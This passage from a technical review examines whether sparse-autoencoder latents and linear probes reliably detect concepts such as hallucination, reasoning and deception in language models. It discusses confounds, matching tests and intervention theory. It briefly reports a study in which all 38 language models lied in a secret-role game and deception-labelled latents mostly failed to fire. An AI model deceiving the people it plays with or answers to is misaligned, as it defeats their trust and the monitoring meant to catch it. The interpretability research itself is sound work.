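where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The learned vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much each token counts, and $\mathbf{v}$ determines what the probe reads there. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues say they used 60 datasets, but the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Either way, the differences rest on a handful of datasets.

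The best case for SAE detectors comes from Xiong and colleagues, who also pool over the whole answer. Their detector, RAGLens, looks for answers that contradict or go beyond the documents given to the model. It takes the 1,000 latents with the highest mutual information with the hallucination label and fits a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve $f_j$ for each latent's pooled activation $\bar z_j$ and adds the results:

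$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{hallucinated}) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(\bar z_j)$$

Xiong and colleagues compared RAGLens with 20 other detectors on two datasets with human labels, RAGTruth and Dolly. It had the highest AUROC in every case:

| Dataset and model | RAGLens | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama2-7B | 0.841 | 0.746 |
| Dolly, Llama2-7B | 0.876 | 0.795 |
| RAGTruth, Llama2-13B | 0.896 | 0.850 |
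| Dolly, Llama2-13B | 0.857 | 0.842 |

Xiong and colleagues selected latents and tested RAGLens on separate data, so ranking latents on the test data doesn't explain this lead. For RAGTruth, they selected latents and fitted the model on the training split, then scored RAGLens on the test split. For Dolly, they selected latents on one half of the data and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. For AggreFact and TofuEval, they selected latents on validation or development data.

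Much of RAGLens's performance comes from its pooling and its additive model. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.884 with Llama2-7B. Reading only the last token lowered this to 0.810, and replacing the additive model with logistic regression lowered it to 0.847. Xiong and colleagues also replaced the latents with entries of the raw activation vector, keeping the selection method and the additive model. With many entries, this version detected about as well as the original. The SAE therefore seems to contribute little to the full detector's accuracy.

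Sparsity may have made detection worse. Xiong and colleagues got better results when they used each latent's value before the activation function, which sets weak values to zero. With Llama3.2-1B on TofuEval, balanced accuracy was 0.687 with these pre-activation values and 0.564 with the usual sparse ones. The pre-activation values are linear functions of the model's activation vector, much like the output of a linear probe.

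RAGLens also transferred poorly between some datasets. With Llama2-7B, a version trained on AggreFact had an AUROC of 0.833 on that dataset's test split but only 0.533 on RAGTruth. A version trained on RAGTruth, which covers three kinds of task, transferred much better, with an AUROC of 0.802 on AggreFact.

### One latent against one raw coordinate

An SAE could still be useful if it concentrated the information in a few latents. Xiong and colleagues found some evidence of this when they reduced the number of inputs to the detector. Its accuracy fell faster with raw activation entries than with latents, especially on AggreFact and TofuEval. But for Llama2-7B, they could choose from 131,072 latents and only 4,096 activation entries. The raw entries may also have been at a disadvantage if Xiong and colleagues took each entry's maximum over the answer, as they did for latents, because Kantamneni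 and colleagues found that this kind of pooling works poorly on raw activations.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, got the opposite result when they compared single latents with single raw coordinates. They used three small language models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-360M) and three tasks: recognising emotions, news topics and the sentiment of film reviews. They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the activations just before the model's output layer and allowed 8 or 32 latents to be active at a time. For each class, they used 600 labelled texts to choose one latent and its sign, then measured that latent's AUROC on another 1,200.

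Xiao and Wilson applied the same selection to the activation's coordinates along the singular directions of the output layer. These are perpendicular directions that the output layer stretches by different amounts when it turns an activation into scores for possible next tokens. No one trained them to represent concepts, yet the selected raw coordinates beat the average SAE score in all 18 settings, by between 0.0002 and 0.184. The settings are not fully independent, because each of the nine combinations of model and task has one raw score, which was compared with SAEs at two sparsity levels. A larger pool of candidates doesn't explain the raw coordinates' higher scores, since these models have only 896 to 1,024 dimensions.

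The result may not carry over to larger SAEs, because Xiao and Wilson trained theirs on only 2,400 texts per task. AUROC also favours coordinates that are nonzero on every text, since a latent that fires on only 40% of one class can score at most 0.70, even if it never fires outside that class. A latent that scores worse in this comparison may therefore still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as flagging a few spans with high confidence.

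### What sparse-probing scores say about an SAE

Researchers also judge SAEs by sparse probing, which measures the accuracy of classifiers built on a few latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the tests in SAEBench, a standard suite for evaluating SAEs. The most reliable was a sparse-probing test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. With one latent per task, the same SAE's scores varied so little across random seeds that a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would be meaningful. An older test with five datasets needed a difference of 0.035.

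Even a test with low noise can rank similar SAEs unreliably. Chanin trained four close variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each. With 16 latents per task, a different variant scored best on the 113-dataset test for each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once would probably have mistaken the effect of the seed for an improvement in the design.

To test whether sparse probing reflects an SAE's quality, Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features. For features that the SAEs were large enough to learn, sparse-probing accuracy tended to be higher in SAEs whose decoder directions matched the true features better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. For features the SAEs were not expected to learn, the correlations were weak or negative.

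However, the scores stop distinguishing between SAEs long before the SAEs match the true features perfectly. With 16 latents, almost every SAE predicted whether a given feature was present with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between its directions and the matching true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAE baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing.

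### What inspecting a latent can add

Researchers can look up what else a latent fires on, which is an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 that fired mainly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They later found the same flaw in the dataset without an SAE, by running their logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of general text and finding that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

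Another latent, with an AUROC of 0.76, seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in the CoLA dataset. It fired on many sentences that the dataset labelled grammatical but that looked wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. On mislabelled sentences, the latent matched the majority verdict much more often than logistic regression did. But its accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as logistic regression's, so it must have done worse on correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression also revealed the labelling errors.

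Xiong and colleagues edited source documents to test what one latent in Llama-3.1-8B responds to. The latent, 37877, fires on precise numbers that the source doesn't support. Its activation dropped when they changed the source to make the model's number correct, but stayed high when they changed the source and the number was still wrong. These are only a few hand-picked cases, but they are better evidence of what the latent tracks than its contribution to an AUROC.

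Xiong and colleagues also intervened on latent 22790 in the same model, which fires just before unsupported numbers and dates, for example on "of" in "at the age of". RAGLens treats a high activation of this latent as a sign of hallucination. When they set the latent to 0 or −20, the model still invented ages of 25 and 30, but when they set it to 20, the model wrote "an unspecified age". In a second example, about a release date, the model wrote "2016" at −20, "in the future" at 0 and "an unspecified time frame" at 20. In both examples, raising a latent that predicts hallucination made the output more faithful. They suggest that the latent reflects the model's awareness that it may be about to hallucinate.

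The paper does not present this as a general remedy. One latent studied in Llama2-13B usually fires only once the false detail has begun, too late to prevent it, and the distance between a latent's activation and the error varies between examples. The paper's correction method instead tells the model which parts of its answer to revise.

Checks like these are easier to start on a latent than on a probe, because sites such as Neuronpedia already show what text activates many latents, and a researcher can examine each latent in a detector separately. That may be a good reason to choose a latent that is only as accurate as a probe. But equal accuracy is not evidence that the SAE isolated the concept, since classifiers on raw activations achieve it without an SAE.

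## What a selected latent may respond to instead of the concept

True and false spans differ in many ways besides truth, and a latent that responds to any of these differences can pass a clean held-out test. To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher needs text in which the concept appears without the properties that usually occur with it, and text in which those properties appear without the concept.

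### How false spans differ from true ones

Suppose a researcher has collected true and false spans from a model's long answers. All of the following properties could plausibly differ between the two classes:

| Property | Why it might differ | A latent that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Particular tokens | Many invented details are dates, page numbers and citations | Digits in brackets |
| Rarity of the entity | Models make more errors about obscure people | Rare surnames |
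| Position in the answer | Well-known facts may come first and doubtful details later | Late positions in a long text |
| Length | Annotators may mark a whole phrase when no single name is wrong | Almost any frequent latent, through max-pooling |
| Topic | Answers about court cases may contain more errors than answers about capital cities | Legal vocabulary |
| Hedging style | Words such as "reportedly" may be more common near invented details | Expressions of doubt |
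| Annotator's habits | An annotator may reject true details that no web page confirms | Subjects with little web coverage |
| Familiarity | The model may know nothing about the subject and guess every detail | Names the model does not recognise |

These properties tend to occur together. An obscure botanist has an unusual name, and both the web and the model probably contain little information about her. Unfamiliarity is especially hard to separate from the concept because it helps cause invented details rather than just coinciding with them in the dataset. A latent that responds to unknown names, like those Ferrando and colleagues found, could therefore rank highly without responding to false details.

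The top-ranked latents can easily be ones that respond to a text's topic or format. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They then ranked latents by the absolute difference in mean activation between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. The top-ranked latents they highlight have the descriptions "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". All four descriptions concern the subject or format of the text, and an order to buy shares contains a quantity whether or not the order is legal. DeLeeuw and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decision-making.

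### When one label fits two concepts

In the worst case, a confound matches the label perfectly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) created such a case from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, by training only on male professors and female nurses. The profession and gender labels were identical, so any separation score would be the same for both. Ranking latents on this data could not show whether a latent responds to nursing or to women.

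Marks and colleagues trained a linear probe for profession on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its predictions matched the person's profession in 61.9% of cases, but matched their gender (professor for men, nurse for women) in 87.4%. These figures imply that the probe correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

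They then used SHIFT to remove the gender information. They used attribution to find the 67 latents that most affected the probe's output, read the text on which each one fires, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised the probe's accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining the probe on the same biased biographies, with the latents still at zero, raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a probe trained on balanced data (93.0%). Setting 55 random latents to zero had no effect. The method needed no labels that separate gender from profession, but it relied on a person recognising that gender was irrelevant. In hallucination data, the person would need to judge whether a latent for obscure subjects is a confound or part of the answer.

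Ablating latents that respond only to individual tokens gives most of this improvement. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE placed directly after the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different tokens. In a later replication, ablating only these ten raised accuracy to 85.6%, about nine-tenths of the improvement from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84%, so the two sets largely carry the same information. Ablating the ten also gave higher accuracy for the worst-performing group, at 72.3% compared with 58.5% for the 45.

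The same replication removed the bias without an SAE. With pronouns and gendered titles deleted from the training biographies, a probe on the model's first layer reached 93.7% accuracy, and one on the fourth layer, the layer Marks and colleagues had used, reached 86.5%. Words such as "she" and "Mr" convey most of the information about gender in this dataset, so SHIFT's success here is weak evidence that SAE latents can separate concepts that aren't marked by particular words.

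### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues tested much more extensively what top-ranked latents respond to. They studied latents that earlier researchers had linked to reasoning by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. Such solutions are full of words like "wait" and "let", so a latent that fires on those words will separate the two kinds of text even if it has nothing to do with reasoning.

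They begin with a mathematical argument that sparsity makes this outcome more likely. Suppose the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", that appears in most reasoning. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE already has one latent for each of the $k$ directions, all perpendicular, so any information it loses is due to sparsity. The latent activations $\mathbf{z}$ are those that minimise

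$$\|\mathbf{h} - W\mathbf{z}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty.

Because the directions are perpendicular, each latent's activation can be worked out separately. The penalty moves every value towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller values to exactly zero. The cue lies along a single direction, so it loses only $\lambda/2$. The rest is divided among $k-1$ directions, with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each. When $k$ is large, most of these values fall below $\lambda/2$ and disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

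$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue keeps 80% of its size, or 64% of its squared length. With 100 other directions, $u$ is 2, and the rest keeps at most 5.4% of its squared length. With 400, it keeps less than 0.01%. They prove a similar result for TopK, where the number of active latents has to grow almost in proportion to $k$ to keep a fixed share of the variation.

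The argument is partly circular, because the cue is the only stable direction in the model. If reasoning had a stable direction of its own, sparsity would preserve it as easily as it preserves the cue. The bound therefore applies to concepts with no single direction, but it doesn't show that reasoning is one of them. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments. The theory may also apply to falsehood, since an invented date and an invented court case have little in common except that both are wrong.

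### Inserting cue words into other text

In their experiments, Ma and colleagues count a latent as a genuine reasoning latent only if it meets three conditions. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text just because it contains typical reasoning phrases. Its activation must also stay about the same when the wording of the reasoning changes.

They compared 1,000 passages of reasoning with 1,000 passages of general text from the Pile, each cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning passages came from either a dataset of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or one of explained answers to general questions. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's $d$. The average $d$ of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the main experiments, so most of them separated the two kinds of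 text fairly well.

Next, they found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into general text. In the simplest version, they added three tokens to a 64-token passage. They also tried replacing words, inserting two- and three-token sequences, and adding tokens with their usual context. For each candidate, they kept the version with the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's $d$.

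The insertions raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the candidates by a $d$ of at least 0.2 in the 14 main configurations, and of 43 to 96% across all 22. A $d$ of 0.2 is a weak effect. If activations were normally distributed, it would separate altered from unaltered passages with an AUROC of only 0.56. Large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8, occurred for 23 to 66% of candidates in the main configurations and for only 1 to 8% in the two Gemma 2 models. Keeping the largest of several effects does not explain these results, because with 500 passages per condition, a $d$ of 0.2 is about three standard errors above zero.

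The activation levels also suggest that many candidates respond partly to cue words and partly to something else in the passage. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on general text, 550 after a few tokens were inserted, and 558 on reasoning. The insertions therefore closed 94% of the gap in means between general text and reasoning. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, which suggests that the insertions closed only about a third of the gap for a typical latent.

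A simpler comparison also suggests that the candidates are not general reasoning latents. For the two Gemma 3 models, the top 100 latents from the mathematics dataset and the top 100 from the general questions had only 11 to 32 in common, depending on the model and layer. Latents that track reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then took the candidates that the insertions barely affected, at most 20 per configuration, and searched for other texts on which their activation did not match the presence of reasoning. They showed Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and passages on which a latent was most active and prompted it to guess what the latent detects. The model then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and was successful if the latent reached at least half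 of its maximum activation on real reasoning. The second reworded a passage of real reasoning, and was successful if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Each round produced five new texts of each kind, and the search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

One latent in Gemma-3-4B fired on passages such as "I'll first identify the core challenges" and seemed to respond to things being handled one at a time. It also fired on instructions for packing china that included "I need to wrap the plates separately". It did not fire on a reworded calculation of the time between half past ten and noon.

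In the main experiments, none of the 248 latents tested this way met the three conditions, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. None of the 126 latents tested in additional experiments met the conditions either.

### How strict the criteria are

A determined search could probably find counterexamples for a good latent too. A full search produces up to 50 texts of each kind and needs only three successes of each kind. If a latent responded correctly to 90% of ordinary texts, and the texts in the search were no harder than those, a full search would still succeed about four times in five. The texts in the search are harder, because Gemini writes them to exploit the latent's weaknesses.

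But the speed of the searches suggests that persistence isn't the main explanation. Ma and colleagues report that 75% of the searches ended within two rounds, after at most ten texts of each kind. A latent that responded correctly to 95% of the texts would fail that quickly less than once in 7,000 searches, so most of the latents must have had a weakness that Gemini could easily exploit. Three searches ran to the ten-round limit, which suggests that Gemini struggled to find enough counterexamples for those latents, but it still judged them to be confounds. The paper gives these search lengths for 153 latents, not 248, and doesn't explain the difference.

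The verdicts also depend on what counts as reasoning. Working out how to pack china could reasonably count as planning, and many of the other supposed non-reasoning texts are similar step-by-step instructions. Gemini wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdicts, so a mistaken idea of reasoning would affect both. It would help to have people judge a sample of the texts without seeing the activations, and to run the same search on latents with uncontroversial meanings, such as one for French text. If those latents failed as often, the test would provide little evidence about reasoning.

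The comparison data also limits the conclusion. Worked mathematics and general web text differ in topic, vocabulary and tone, so many top-ranked latents unsurprisingly reflect those differences. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems might have produced better candidates. A 64-token passage is also too short to show much of a long argument. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out latents that respond to both cue words and reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many latents. Their results are a strong reason not to name a latent from an unmatched comparison, but don't establish that SAEs contain no information about reasoning.

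Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment, adding the decoder directions of the top three latents to Gemma-3-12B at twice each latent's maximum activation. They describe the effect on benchmark scores as small, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent and to 20.2% with another. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering may therefore have damaged the model's ability to give usable answers, in which case the drops would be weak evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning.

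### Matching on other variables

When a dataset records the likely confounds, a researcher can check a latent against them without writing new text. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that estimates a particle's direction. The model was trained on simulated data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from particle collisions. The researchers searched the 1,024 latents of the model's SAE for ones that separate clean events from events dominated by weak signals that are more likely to be noise.

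They ranked the latents on one set of events, then paired clean and noisy events that were similar in the number of light pulses, the total charge of the pulses, the number of reliable pulses, and the two angles of the particle's direction. A latent that responds only to bright events would no longer separate clean from noisy events well, because both events in a pair are about equally bright. To pass as a primary candidate, a latent needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 before matching and had to keep separating the two classes under every version of the matching that the data allowed.

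For clean events, only latent 640 passed:

| Latent | AUROC before matching | Lowest AUROC after matching | Clean events among top 1% of activations, relative to average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.913 | 0.818 | 15.4 times | Accepted |
| 1006 | 0.698 | 0.699 | 14.9 times | Kept as secondary |
| 751 | 0.631 | 0.550 | 6.1 times | Rejected |
| 946 | 0.601 | 0.510 | 15.2 times | Rejected |

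Latent 946 shows why a latent's strongest examples aren't enough to name it. Clean events were 15 times more common among its top activations than in the whole dataset, almost the same ratio as for latent 640. But latent 946 fired on only 1.4% of events, and its AUROC after matching was close to chance.

Latent 640 kept its AUROC on held-out events (0.911), but matching events on the other variables lowered it to 0.787, so some of its score came from those variables. It also separated bright clean events from dim clean ones (AUROC 0.821), so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues called it a "bright-clean" latent.

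The researchers tested the opposite class in the same way and again found one latent that passed, number 195. Its held-out AUROC was 0.840, and matching did not lower it much. This test was weaker because the number of reliable pulses almost completely determines whether an event is clean or noisy, so the researchers found no usable pairs when they tried to match on that number. Matching men and women within each profession in the biased biographies would fail for the same reason, and separating two properties that always occur together requires new data.

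Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also added artificial noise pulses to the events, which raised the activation of latent 195 and lowered that of latent 640, as expected from their names. They then trained the SAE with other random seeds and repeated the search. A latent resembling 640 appeared in all four SAEs and met the full criteria in three, while the equivalent of latent 195 met them only in the original SAE.

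The last step of their protocol is ablation, with latents of similar firing rate as controls. Whether a latent matters in this test depends on which output one measures. Setting latent 640 to zero changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the controls, while replacing the whole activation vector with its average changed the estimated direction by 56 degrees. The model therefore hardly used latent 640 to estimate direction. But when the researchers trained a second output to predict the size of the direction error, ablating the same latent raised the predicted error plus one degree by about 36%, far more than ablating the controls did.

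### Latents that miss part of the concept

A latent can also fail to activate when the concept is present. This happens when an SAE divides a concept among several latents, which is known as feature splitting. For example, an SAE might have separate latents for invented dates, citations, names and places instead of one latent for all invented details.

Splitting makes it easier for a confound to rank first. If each of those four latents fires on a different quarter of the false spans and on no true ones, each has an AUROC of 0.625. The rare-surname latent from earlier scores 0.85. A researcher who kept only the top latent would choose the surname latent, even though the other four together would separate the classes perfectly.

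In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) tested how well SAE latents identify a word's first letter and found a less visible form of splitting, which they call feature absorption. A latent may seem to fire on all words that begin with "s" but fail to fire on a particular word, such as "short", that has its own latent.

The sparsity penalty can explain why a general latent for words that start with "s" doesn't fire on "short". Suppose "short" has an activation of 1 along the direction for an initial "s" and 1 along a perpendicular direction for its meaning. Two separate latents would need activations of 1 each, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single latent whose decoder direction is midway between those directions can represent the word with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours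 a "short" latent that includes the initial "s", which makes the general latent unnecessary for that word.

Similarly, a latent for invented details could fail to fire on invented court cases if a more specific latent covers them. Its description would look right, because every example on which it fires would be an invented detail. Finding the gaps requires listing the false spans on which it doesn't fire. If a linear probe still detects falsehood in those spans and another latent regularly fires on them, splitting or absorption is a likely cause. The same problem complicates Ma and colleagues' rewording test. A latent that doesn't fire on reworded reasoning may be detecting surface wording, or it may cover only one kind of reasoning while other latents cover the rest. Chanin and colleagues found that the match between latents and a linear probe's direction depends on the SAE's width and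 sparsity, so trying another SAE can show whether a gap comes from the model or from one particular SAE.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found latents that did not fire when their descriptions suggested they should. They had language models play a game in which the model secretly leads one side and the other players demand to know which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then looked at Gemma Scope latents with automatic descriptions such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech". Four of these latents did not fire during most of the lies, while one described as "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably.

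Splitting or absorption may be responsible, but the latents' descriptions may also be misleading. A latent that fires on novels about betrayal responds to deception as a subject, and a player who lies by saying "I am a Liberal" does not mention deception. The secrecy latent may not detect lying either, because a game about secret roles involves secrecy even when the player is honest. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and their samples are small.

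### A checklist for true and false spans

These tests can be adapted to a latent selected on true and false spans. The researcher should set the pass marks in advance and use spans that played no part in choosing the latent:

1. Keep the name and wording, and replace the false fact with the true one.
2. Keep the wording, and replace the person with a famous one for whom the statement is also false.
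3. Keep the person and the fact, and change the wording.
4. Insert the tokens on which the latent is most active into true spans.
5. Pair each false span with a true one of similar rarity, position, length, topic and type, and recompute the AUROC on the pairs.
6. List the false spans on which the latent is silent, and check which other latents fire there.
7. Run the same tests on a linear probe, and on a latent whose meaning is not in doubt.

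The first three tests can be illustrated with Edith Varnholme, the hypothetical botanist. Suppose a model writes that she studied in Leiden, when she actually studied in Ghent. Four latents might fire on this span for different reasons:

| Text | Latent for false facts | Latent for rare surnames | Latent for unfamiliar people | Latent for "who studied in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edith Varnholme, who studied in Leiden | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
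| Edith Varnholme, who studied in Ghent | Silent | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Albert Einstein, who studied in Madrid | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Leiden, where Edith Varnholme took her degree | Fires | Fires | Fires | Silent |

Correcting the fact separates the latent for false facts from the other three, because only that latent stops activating. This edit is not enough on its own, since a latent for the word "Leiden" would also stop activating. The sentence about Einstein would distinguish these two latents, because it contains a false fact but does not mention Leiden. The latents for surnames and for unfamiliar people behave identically in this table. To tell them apart, the researcher could use a famous person with a rare surname, or an obscure person called Smith.

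Correcting the fact is a fair test only if the model gets that fact right when asked directly. A model with no information about Varnholme's education has no basis for treating Leiden and Ghent differently, so no latent can pass. A latent that tracks guessing should fire on both cities, because the model is guessing even when the city is correct. It would then fail a test based on true and false labels, even though it tracks something closer to what many people mean by hallucination. The researcher therefore has to decide before running the test whether the latent is supposed to track falsehood or guessing.

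Matching can discard much of the data. In the surname example, 400 of the 500 false spans and 50 of the 500 true spans contain a rare surname. Pairing false spans with true spans of the same kind gives at most 50 pairs with rare surnames and 100 with common ones. The surname latent's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.5 on these pairs, as it should, but 350 of the false spans are left unmatched. With 150 spans in each class, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, and matching on position and length as well would leave even fewer spans. It is more efficient to plan for this when collecting the data, for example by asking about equally obscure people and choosing questions that the model sometimes gets right.

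## Why prediction does not settle what an intervention will do

Suppose a model has only two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal to each other on every prompt, and its output is $x_2$. A probe that uses only $x_1$ predicts the output perfectly, on new prompts as well as old ones. But adding 1 to $x_1$ while the model runs leaves the output unchanged, because the output doesn't depend on $x_1$.

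Better statistics can't determine what an intervention will do. If one latent has its decoder direction along $x_1$ and another along $x_2$, and each fires in proportion to its coordinate, they have the same activation on every prompt and therefore the same AUROC, correlation and p-value. Knockoffs would show that neither adds anything once the other is known. Yet of the two, only the second changes the output when ablated.

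### What natural prompts leave open

Many other models would produce the same data. For any number $t$, consider a model whose output is

$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

On natural prompts $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so the last term is zero and the output is $X$ for every $t$. Recording activations and outputs on natural prompts therefore can't distinguish models with different values of $t$, however many prompts are used. But adding 1 to $x_1$ changes the output by $t$. The original model has $t=0$, so this edit has no effect. With $t=1$ the output depends only on $x_1$ and the edit raises it by 1, while with $t=-3$ the edit lowers it by 3.

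Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $V$ contain every direction that can be built from the differences between the activations of natural prompts. Take a vector $\boldsymbol\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and one observed activation $\mathbf{a}$, and define

$$F_{\boldsymbol\zeta}(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol\zeta\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{a})$$

The added term is zero on every natural prompt, so $F$ and $F_{\boldsymbol\zeta}$ agree on all the observed data. If an intervention changes the activation by $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ on average, its average effect under the two functions differs by $\bar{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\boldsymbol\zeta$. If $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is not entirely in $V$, we can choose $\boldsymbol\zeta$ to make this difference any number. In that case, no statistic computed from natural activations and outputs can determine the size of the average effect,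 or even its sign.

With $n$ prompts, $V$ has at most $n-1$ dimensions, while the activations across all of a prompt's tokens have many thousands of dimensions. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most 11 prompts, and the component of a typical steering edit outside $V$ had more than 99.9% of the edit's length. Larger samples would cover more directions. If activations varied in every direction across all possible prompts, the theorem would no longer rule out learning the effect from enough data. Estimates would still be poor for directions with very little variation.

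The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a broad class of smooth functions, but an interpretability researcher usually has the actual model and can compute how its output responds to an edit. The theorem is therefore a reason to use the model's weights as well as its recorded activations.

### Three ways a probe's prediction can be wrong

For a small edit, the response depends on the gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation. If an intervention adds $\Delta(\mathbf{h})$ to the activation $\mathbf{h}$, its attribution is

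$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\mathbf{h})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{h})\big]$$

where the average runs over prompts. One backward pass through the model, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient needed for every latent at once.

A correlation doesn't predict the size of an intervention's effect, so Guo and colleagues convert it into a prediction. They fit a line that predicts the output from a latent's score, the dot product of its decoder direction with the activation vector at the last token. They multiply the slope by the average change in the score to get the probe-implied change, $\rho$. The fitted line is a probe with a single input, unlike the linear probes in earlier sections. A correlation, or a difference in means between two classes, is the same slope in different units.

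The gap between the two predictions is exactly

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The first term, $s$, arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is $x^3$. The line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, so the probe implies that adding 1 to the activation raises the output by 1. The gradient is $3x^2$, which is 3 at both points, so the attribution is 3 and $s$ is $1 - 3 = -2$.

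The second term, $c$, arises when the latent's score varies with other parts of the activation that the edit doesn't change. In the model at the start of this section, the probe implies a change of 1 because $x_2$ always rises with $x_1$ on natural prompts, but the attribution of an edit to $x_1$ is 0, so $c$ is 1. Such correlation seems to be the norm in real models. Guo and colleagues estimate that other directions at the same token can predict about 99% of the variance in a typical selected latent's score.

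The third term, $e$, arises when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity to it. This can happen with ablation, which removes more where the latent is more active, but not with steering by a fixed amount. Suppose a latent's activation $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often, the output is $x^2/4$, and a researcher sets the activation to zero. The average edit is −1 and the slope is 1/2, so the probe implies a change of −1/2. The gradient, $x/2$, is 0 where the edit is 0 and 1 where the edit is −2. Multiplying gradient by edit gives 0 and −2, so the attribution is their average, −1, and $e$ is −1/2.

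The third term can be large for rare latents. If a latent fires on 1% of prompts, always at the same strength, the standard deviation of its activation is about ten times the mean. Even a weak correlation between its activation and the gradient can then make their covariance larger than the product of their averages. In the language models that Guo and colleagues tested, the covariance was larger than this product for 17 to 52% of the selected latents, depending on the model.

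Attribution is itself only an approximation, as these examples show when one works out the effect of the full edit:

| Example | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Effect of the full edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to $x$, output $x^3$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Add 1 to $x_1$, output $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $x$ to zero, output $x^2/4$ | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |

In the last example, the probe predicts the effect of the ablation exactly. The attribution predicts twice that effect, because the gradient shrinks as the activation falls towards zero. Tests are therefore needed to show which prediction is better for real latents.

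### The gap in four language models

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, giving a word's last letter, and adding numbers. The output was the model's log-probability for the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to evaluate them.

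They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. If they had pooled all the prompts, a latent that fires on prompts about France could have seemed to affect the output only because "Paris" is easier for the model to predict than other capitals. They selected the candidates with FDFI, a method for scoring the importance of variables that are correlated with each other.

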